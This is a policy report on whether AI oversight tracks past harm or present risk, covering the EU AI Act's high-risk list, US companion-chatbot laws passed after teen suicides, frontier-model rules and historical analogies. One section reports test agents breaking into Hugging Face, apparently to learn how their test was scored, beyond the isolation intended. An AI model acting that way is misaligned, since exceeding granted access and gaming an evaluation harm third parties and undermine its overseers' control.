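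| Law enforcement | Predicting who will offend or become a victim; lie detectors | An Amsterdam tool had used postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, to predict children's future offending |
| Migration and borders | Assessing visa and asylum applications | Britain had dropped a visa algorithm after allegations of discrimination |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law; influencing votes | Automated decisions in court could undermine fair trials |

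The Commission's evidence consists mostly of court rulings, research findings and allegations, with few identified victims. One exception, described in a footnote, is the British authorities' use of speech recognition to detect cheating in English tests for student visas, which reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. The harm was serious but not physical, and the Commission gave it no special prominence.

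Politics also affected the list. In 2020 the Parliament had proposed its own list, which largely overlapped with the Commission's. The Commission left out algorithmic trading because a detailed regulation already covered it. It left out taxation because it thought existing law was sufficient and saw too little evidence of harm from AI. It also left out elections, expecting other legislation to cover them, but legislators added them to the list in the final Act.

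### How far the scandals explain the list

Three scandals come up often in discussions of the Act, and each matches an entry in Annex III.

In the Dutch benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. It chose whom to check using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which closely matches this case. But the affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, only three months before the Commission published its proposal, and work on the proposal had begun in 2018. The Dutch welfare case in the table concerns a different system, SyRI, which combined government records to flag possible fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague found that SyRI lacked transparency and interfered too much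 with private life.

COMPAS is American software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' overall rates of rearrest differ, so the dispute was about which measure of fairness to use. Annex III covers software of this kind. The European Commission cited European examples in its discussion of predictive policing, including Amsterdam's ProKid, the children's tool in the table. It considered a request from more than 60 campaign groups to ban such systems but thought requirements on transparency, accuracy and human oversight would be enough. Legislators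 later banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling a person.

The best-known biased hiring tool was closer to a near miss than an injury. Amazon trained an experimental program on CVs it had received over ten years, most of them from men, and the program learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it and said recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. Nobody has identified an applicant who lost a job because of it. Recruitment was still on both the Parliament's list and the Commission's, which suggests that strict oversight does not require known victims.

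*Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications*, by Ceross, Lütz and colleagues, matches the listed uses to documented violations of people's rights. The matches are useful to anyone who has to assess such systems, but they are not evidence of why the drafters chose those uses, because Ceross, Lütz and colleagues compiled the cases afterwards to explain the list.

A better explanation for much of Annex III is that employers, banks, police forces and welfare offices were making these decisions long before they had AI. Europe already had discrimination and data protection laws that applied to many of them. The Commission was concerned that AI made those laws hard to enforce, because a rejected applicant may not know that a program was involved, let alone be able to prove that it discriminated. *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) similarly justifies listing employment by the effect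 AI systems may have on people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work. This is path dependence too, but the drafters started from rights people already had and did not need a disaster to extend them to software.

### Article 7: how a use gets onto the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

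The Commission has to consider eleven criteria when it compares risks. One is whether the use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns, for instance in reports to national authorities. Others include how widely the system is or will likely be used, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can avoid the system, and whether the harm can be undone. The Commission also has to consider the system's benefits. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, and the Commission has some discretion in applying them.

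Past harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adding a use to the list. On paper, Article 7 reflects present risk more closely than the FDA's proposed grades for generative AI devices, because its criteria include the number of people exposed. The recital explaining the method, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also refers to the severity and probability of a possible harm. But Article 7 allows additions only within the eight areas, so a use outside them can't be added this way, however many people it harms.

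The European Commission must review the list, Annex III of the Act, every year. *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, was the first such review and proposed no change. Officials consulted national governments and received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, about a fifth of whom wanted additions to the list or questioned whether it needed new areas. They also examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had recorded in its monitor between January 2024 and May 2025.

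Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law, and about a tenth involved Annex I products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The officials examined about 30% of the incidents more closely. One third of these, roughly 380, were likely to fall within the areas of Annex III, and many of those already matched a listed use. The Commission acknowledged that the data, which came mostly from media reports, were incomplete and often lacked detail.

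Evidence of actual harm counted for more in this review than the wording of Article 7 might suggest. The Commission noted that it had found no incidents involving AI for people teaching themselves. It saw "scant evidence" for a high-risk classification of AI that helps officials decide who gets a firearms licence or a permit to work with explosives, and opted for monitoring. The Commission had proposed its original list in 2021 despite scarce evidence of harm, but in 2026 it treated scarce evidence as a reason not to add to the list.

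There was a case for waiting, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply, the guidelines on them were unfinished, and most of the governments consulted thought changes premature. But the Commission also wrote in its review that public concern or technological novelty was not enough, and that a new use must pose a "demonstrable and comparable risk". That standard will be hard to meet early, because when few authorities monitor a system, proof of such a risk is unlikely to emerge until a number of people have been hurt.

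### A hiring filter and a companion chatbot

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a large retailer. Software scores the 2,000 applications and passes the top 50 to a recruiter, and hers is not among them. That evening she talks about the rejection with a companion chatbot she uses most nights.

The hiring filter is not part of an Annex I product, so the first route doesn't apply. On the second route, point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI intended to analyse and filter job applications. The developer could still escape if the filter posed no significant risk of harm and met one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems* sets out as amended:

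- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that only converts CVs into a standard format could meet the first condition. The filter in the example can't rely on any of the conditions, because it determines which applications a person reads. It would be high-risk even if the retailer called its work preparatory, since the exemptions never apply to AI that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. The European Commission's published examples of high-risk systems include job-matching and ranking tools for recruiters. According to DLA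 Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a law firm's commentary, a system can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision, as long as its output heavily influences who advances.

A developer who claims an exemption must document the reasons and register the product before selling it. Authorities can ask for the documents, but nobody has to approve the claim in advance. The Act relies on developers to judge their own products when they have the most to gain from a lenient judgement.

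The companion chatbot is also outside Annex I, unless its maker presents it as a treatment. A chatbot marketed for depression would probably be a medical device, and would be high-risk if it needed a certificate from an outside body. Annex III does not list companionship, emotional support or general conversation, so the woman's chatbot is not high-risk, even if she confides in it for hours a day.

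A small change in design could make an AI companion high-risk. Annex III lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion that infers sadness from the sound of a user's voice is therefore high-risk, but one that infers it from her typed messages is not. The FDA similarly uses the type of input to distinguish software that reads a scan from software that reads a report of it. Either version of the companion might detect the user's distress and respond badly.

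Other parts of the Act still apply to the companion chatbot. Its maker must tell users they are talking to a machine, and the Act prohibits AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which such chatbots often run. But the chatbot's maker doesn't have to certify before sale that it meets the high-risk requirements.

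During the 2026 review, one EU government asked whether self-help chatbots outside medical device law should be high-risk, and several respondents brought up companion chatbots. The European Commission replied that most self-help chatbots did not fit the uses now on the list, and that it would monitor both types. It may not have the power to add companion chatbots, because Article 7 requires a new use to fall within one of the list's eight areas. The closest area is access to essential services, and a companion chatbot would be hard to describe as an essential service.

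### What changed in 2026

The hiring filter's legal status has had no practical effect so far, because the high-risk duties don't yet apply. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Commission had wanted the Annex III duties to start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around even if the standards are late again.

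The amendments also narrowed the product route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, or only helps users with matters unrelated to safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An outside assessment required only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as the risk of radio interference, also no longer makes the AI in a product high-risk. This corrected a flaw in the inherited system, under which an old rule about radio spectrum could have subjected AI to strict oversight.

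The Parliament announced that, under a separate change, machinery manufacturers would no longer face overlapping product safety rules. The Commission had foreseen the overlap in 2021, when it was already revising the machinery law to cover AI with safety functions.

The Parliament said the omnibus left the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach unchanged. Article 6 still classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, with the same four exemptions. The omnibus's one notable extension of the Act was a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

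The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, in May. The draft's general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), explains the approach. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offers a method for classifying products, since the range of products is too wide for a complete list. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) goes through the listed uses one at a time.

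These examples will matter because developers decide for themselves whether a system is on the list. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a product may be high-risk if its advertisements encourage a high-risk use, even if the company claims to intend something else. A general writing assistant advertised to recruiters for ranking applicants could therefore be high-risk. In the foreword to *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency raises the related question of how people may interpret certain provisions of the Act, and stresses the effect of AI on decisions about benefits and asylum.

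### Is the list arbitrary?

Critics can point to odd boundaries in the list. Annex III covers AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not for car or home insurance. It covers credit scores, but respondents to the European Commission's consultation complained that it does not clearly cover software that screens tenants or decides who can get a phone contract. Losing a flat can be worse than being refused a loan. The Commission marked these cases for clarification or monitoring and is also watching AI in debt collection.

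Every list of high-risk uses has boundaries, and defenders of lists think the certainty is worth it. In 2021 the European Commission considered giving companies general criteria and letting them assess their own risk. It accepted that this might catch dangerous uses the list had missed, but rejected the idea because companies would have been unsure whether the rules applied to them. In the consultation, about 42% of respondents supported limiting the new requirements to high-risk uses, while 31% had doubts. Small businesses favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, but more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

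Others would prefer rules sector by sector, because specialists know their fields and could fit the rules to each use. A bank regulator, for example, would handle credit scoring. The Commission also considered this but objected that authorities in different sectors would have no common forum and no power to run joint investigations, even though a single hiring or scoring product may concern several of them. An earlier policy paper and the Parliament had proposed naming high-risk sectors first and then looking for high-risk uses within them. The Commission thought broad sectors were a poor guide to risk, because document-management software may be low-risk even in the justice system, and a use may be dangerous in a sector classed as low-risk. In practice the Act is a compromise, since carmakers and aviation firms already deal mainly with their own regulators, and the relief for machinery was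 a step in the same direction.

The fixed areas are harder to defend than the odd boundaries within them. In its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the campaign group EDRi asked legislators to let the Commission update the areas as well as the uses. Predictability is a weak reason to refuse, because companies could get the same notice of a new area as of a new use. A better reason is that the EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only non-essential changes to the Commission, and deciding that a whole new part of life needs strict oversight is arguably a choice for elected politicians. But this makes adding an area slow. The Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028, and any new one would then need legislation.

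## New AI rules that followed an injury, and those that did not

Companion chatbots are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, but by September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws about them. All twelve acted after a teenager's death. Other recent AI rules, including the EU's duties for the large models behind chatbots, did not follow an injury. The table sorts the main rules by what preceded them.

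| Rule | Harm before it | Date of the rule | Earlier draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion chatbot rules | Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024; lawsuit, October 2024 | 2025; in force that November | Yes, bills from the 2024 session |
| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | General reports of danger, no leading case | August 2025 | Only a bill from the same year |
| California's SB 243 | Setzer's death; death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | October 2025 | Before Raine's death, but not before Setzer's |
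| California's Adam's Law | Raine's death; lawsuit, August 2025 | September 2026 | Yes, a bill vetoed in 2025 |
| EU ban on "nudifying" AI | Sexualised fake images, a scandal by January 2026 | June 2026 | Only a bill on other matters |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | None | Agreed December 2023; in force August 2025 | Yes, proposals from 2022 |
| California's SB 53 on frontier models | None | September 2025 | Yes, a stricter bill vetoed in 2024 |
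| US early access to top models, and export controls on them | None | June 2026 | No, but export law already existed |
| Safety rules for recombinant DNA research | None | Pause 1974–1975; guidelines 1976 | No |

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no court decided what had caused his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible (Fortune, 2026).

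New York was the first of the twelve states to act, through its 2025 budget. The rules drew on bills that Senator Kristen Gonzalez had introduced in the 2024 session, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. The regular session ended in June, four months before Garcia sued, so the bills were probably not a response to Setzer's death, although his case may have helped them pass.

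California's bill was introduced after the death, on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit, according to Plural Policy's *SB 243* (2025), a legislative record. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said the Florida case had made the danger to children clear, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). The bill required operators to remind users at least every three hours that they were talking to a machine, to have a procedure for users who mentioned suicide, and to undergo regular outside audits. It also let injured users sue. Garcia testified for it, while industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed it.

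The bill was still pending when Raine's parents sued in August. Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the bill gained much of its support after Raine's death. It passed in September by 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. By then, amendments had weakened it by narrowing its requirements and removing the outside audits, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October and vetoed a stricter bill that would have required chatbots to be unable to encourage self-harm or violence, according to Mealey's *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (2025).

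Parts of the vetoed bill returned in Adam's Law, named after Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, operators must assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing it or changing it substantially, and must submit to independent audits whose findings go to the state's attorney general. They must also have a way to establish users' ages and must notify a parent if there is a credible threat that a child will imminently self-harm. The law also limits how long minors can use the chatbots, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

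This comes close to strict oversight, because companies have duties before release, and auditors and courts can check on them afterwards. But no official has to accept the risk assessment, so DeepHealth's chest X-ray software had to meet a stricter standard than a chatbot that children confide in.

AI companies influenced what the law contained. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, a year after it had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part. Anthropic does not have to comply, because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI eventually supported the law and said it expected the law to set the standard for young people's safety. A large company that already faces lawsuits may well prefer one clear standard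 to many, so its support does not show whether the law is weak or strong.

Legislators had much weaker evidence of cause than in 1937, when a laboratory identified the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide within days. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute told a conference panel that such causal links are hard to prove, and even harder for chatbots than for social media because the conversations are often one-to-one. But the families had written records of conversations with a named product, which the victims of scattered drug poisonings lacked. The victims were also children, as many were in the elixir and thalidomide disasters. Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, told the same panel that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children".

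The resulting laws closely match the circumstances of the deaths. All twelve require procedures to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help, and ten add duties for minors (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). This close match can leave gaps. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, a description that fits the app Setzer used better than ChatGPT, the general assistant Raine used. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid this problem by covering any bot that simulates human conversation.

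At least eight states have passed separate laws on chatbots that offer therapy. Illinois prohibits the use of AI to make therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative work, according to a notice from the state's licensing department, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). Bob Morgan, a state legislator who promoted the law, cited "real-world dangers" in *Illinois Becomes First State to Ban AI Therapists* (Bob Morgan for Illinois). But Illinois already required human therapists to have a licence, and the new law mainly extended that requirement to software. The existing requirement explains the law better than any injury does. The law also protects therapists from a cheap competitor, so their interests may have played a part.

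State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New York's governor signed a second, stricter chatbot law on 28 October. It lists a dozen "unsafe" features that companion chatbots may not use with children, including flattery and claims to have emotions, and the state can seek to have an offending chatbot shut down. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says the broad wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The same month, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to children and deception of adults, using consumer protection laws that predate chatbots.

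### Sexualised fake images and the EU ban

Nudifying apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. They had hurt people for years before the EU banned them. In September 2023, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had made and shared fake nude images of them. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act three months later without banning the apps. A 2024 directive required member states to criminalize sharing such images but did not restrict the apps.

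In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed a few weeks earlier, did not include a ban on using AI to make such images. Legislators added one during negotiations, and the European Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026. The ban also covers the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.

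The timing makes a link with the Grok scandal probable. The victims' injuries were mostly not physical, but the images were visible, showed identifiable people, and came from a single well-known product. Legislators could respond within six months because they were already amending the Act through a bill meant to lighten regulation. An injury had also helped an older bill to pass in 1962.

### Rules for the most powerful models

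The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models. National governments were discussing such duties in 2022, and the question became urgent when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The final Act requires developers to document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

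No injury led to these duties. Between the proposal and the final Act, a new product became extremely popular. This fits the explanation that strict rules follow novelty. It also partly fits the explanation that they follow present risk, because the number of people exposed had grown so fast.

In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess the risks of AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to be able to shut them down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked three academics to lead a report on what the state should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that evidence for a policy should include more than observed harms. It could also come from modelling, simulations, comparisons with other industries, and adversarial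 testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Bommasani and colleagues also cited path dependence as a reason to act early. They used the early internet to argue that initial choices about a technology's design and governance are hard to undo, so safety should be part of them. They recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events, but did not endorse any particular bill. Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law, three months after the report. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also addresses the safety of advanced models, on 19 December, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

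Legislators can write rules without an injury, but in California only the milder version became law. The evidence is mixed on whether an injury decides how strict a rule will be. After Setzer's death, the Assembly still removed audits from SB 243, and in June 2026 the federal government took a very strict measure against AI models that had not injured anyone.

In the spring, attention turned to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in software the internet depends on. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De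 Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both the order and the export controls.

The United States built its modern export controls during the Cold War to keep military technology from its rivals. Officials facing a new danger used a strong power they already had, as the FDA did when it applied the 1968 radiation law to the Therac-25's software. In September, more than two dozen AI safety advocates asked the White House to publish the terms of its voluntary framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

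### Recombinant DNA

Half a century earlier, biologists had set up safety rules before any injury occurred. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that such a bacterium might escape and spread. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying kinds of work.

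The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) why control was possible when so little was known. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions, and the researchers were a small community of experts who knew each other. He admits that the scientists may have judged the risk well, or may have gambled and been lucky.

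Asilomar is the clearest counterexample here to the claim that strict rules need an injury, but it is hard to apply to AI. The biologists depended on grants and had no product to sell, so they lost time and some prestige by pausing. AI companies fund their own work and would lose customers to any rival that did not pause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The breach physically injured no one, but it was a near miss for something worse.

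Politicians responded quickly. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", sent the company 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation (LaCasse). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

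Most of the proposals that gained attention afterwards were older than the break-in. In September Newsom signed two bills that legislators had introduced in early 2025. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Representative Ted Lieu wanted a federal law to include a shutdown requirement, which had been part of SB 1047 in 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023.

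Some of the new activity had a different cause. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. People close to the talks said they were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. By then, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. In late October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

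The break-in therefore seems to have mainly sped up an existing agenda, though its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the resignation and the companies' change of position. If it does change the agenda, it will probably do so by drawing attention to what happens inside companies before they release a model. The agents did their damage during a test, so requiring approval before sale, as drug law does, would not have prevented it.

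Some theorists doubt that such incidents slow the companies down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe would hurt both, whoever caused it. Since each would suffer it whether they deployed first or second, its size does not affect when they deploy. Tan concludes that "warning shots", smaller disasters that reveal the danger, would not stop the race unless they also changed what the winner stood to gain. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, and it does not cover governments that impose liability after a warning shot, which Tan thinks could help.

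### Borrowed injuries

Advocates of strict AI rules often cite disasters that AI did not cause. They might point to thalidomide to support approval before release, or to Chernobyl to support international inspections. This report calls such examples borrowed injuries. The argument runs as follows:

1. A technology hurt many people because nobody had checked it properly.
2. AI resembles that technology in the ways that matter.
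3. Governments should therefore check AI before it hurts people on the same scale.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. As critics of an "FDA for AI" point out, a general-purpose model is not a fixed product like thalidomide, so the analogy is little help in deciding what evidence companies should have to produce.

Another weakness is that a famous disaster may be a poor guide to the size of a risk. Parson cites estimates that about 35 people died soon after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion and that radiation will eventually kill about 4,000 more. Air pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. People who use Chernobyl as an analogy invoke the fear it inspired as well as its lessons, and that fear was out of proportion to the deaths. But the fear also helped bring about strict controls on civilian nuclear power, which are probably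 one reason its death toll is low.

Nuclear technology is the most common source of such comparisons in research on AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They fall into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. Some propose requiring AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed limit, as nuclear plant operators must.

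Hatz found that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems such as deterrence and shows them what failed. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. The history also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered radical ideas in the 1940s.

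Many of the works also stress the limits of the comparison. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments don't agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. The last difference matters most when the injury is borrowed from another technology, because a real disaster can create agreement that something must be done, while a borrowed one mainly persuades people who already accept the comparison. Hatz's sample also consists of works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often it misleads them.

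### Collingridge's dilemma and Parson's answer

Rules written before an injury face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to choose the right controls. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist change. An injury can overcome these obstacles, as it did with drugs, but by then people have been hurt.

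Parson thinks the dilemma is real but not universal. He considers knowledge and control separately and finds that a government can often manage a risk if either is strong. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a pollutant chemists already understand, so regulators need not wait for victims. With airliners and nuclear plants, nobody can predict every way a disaster could happen, but a limited number of expert operators run them and can build in several layers of protection. Recombinant DNA was an extreme example, with very little knowledge and very strong control.

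He says regulators struggle most when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in a widely used product, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He says they also struggle when the harm depends on how people use a technology, as with teenagers and smartphones, or when the technology has no clear boundary, such as AI.

Ten years later, his test makes more sense applied to each use of AI. Discrimination by a hiring filter is a familiar harm, which helps explain how the EU could list recruitment as high-risk without known victims. A few companies with very large data centres train the most advanced models, so governments know whom to regulate even though they know little about the risk. The harm from a companion chatbot depends on private conversations, and many companies offer these chatbots. If Parson is right, rules for companion chatbots were the most likely to wait for an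 injury, and they came only after one.

Parson recommends that governments take speculative risks more seriously, provided that people state their uncertainty openly. He thinks governments should sometimes control a technology more than the evidence requires, and tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. He would also give expert agencies more power to decide what falls within their rules than Article 7 of the EU AI Act does. He acknowledges that elected politicians would lose some authority to experts, and that companies would need a way to challenge decisions based on weak evidence.

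His answer depends on governments being able to loosen rules that turn out to be unnecessary. The recombinant DNA guidelines show that this can happen, but they were grant conditions that an agency could revise without a new law. A statute such as the US definition of a medical device is much harder to change, so a precaution written into one could become another inherited category that remains in force after the reasons for it are gone.

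## Does oversight track past harm or present risk? The evidence

Individual rules that have outlasted the danger behind them are easy to find, but judging whether oversight in general matches present risk requires comparing many risks at once. Most studies that have done this covered pollution, medicine and everyday hazards, and were done before AI was in wide use. They found a poor match between oversight and risk, but their explanations for it are weaker because none of them measured past injuries.

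### The price of a year of life

If governments acted only on the size of a risk and the cost of reducing it, saving a year of life would cost about the same in every field, because they would expand the cheapest measures until those were no longer cheaper than the rest. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures that lower the chance of early death. They adjusted the figures to a common method where they could, then compared the net cost of each measure per year of life saved.

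| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

The typical toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the typical medical measure. In a summary for the NCPA, an American free-market think tank, Tengs reports that controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus refineries cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved. But half of all toxin controls cost more than $2.8 million per year of life saved, so the $5.4 million figure is weak evidence that past radiation injuries made the rules unusually strict.

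In a follow-up, Tengs, John Graham and others examined 185 measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000 years.

A legal critic replied that many of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect. No authority had required at least 59 of the toxin controls, yet the follow-up assumed, based on expert opinion, that some firms had adopted them voluntarily. This objection is serious because a very expensive rule raises the median even if an agency rejects it, which is what a regulator guided by present risk should do. The 150-fold gap therefore describes the measures that economists analysed, which may differ a lot from those that governments adopted. Counting only years of life also makes a control that protects a river look more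 wasteful than it is.

### The EPA compares its priorities with its experts' rankings

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its priorities with its staff's view of the risks. Morgenstern (1987) describes the exercise in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, and his policy office published it as *Unfinished Business*. About 75 managers and specialists divided the agency's field into 31 problems. Over nine months, four groups each ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or losses of "welfare", such as damaged buildings and poor visibility. The table compares some of the results with the agency's effort and national opinion polls.

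| Problem | Risk, according to EPA experts | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Other indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

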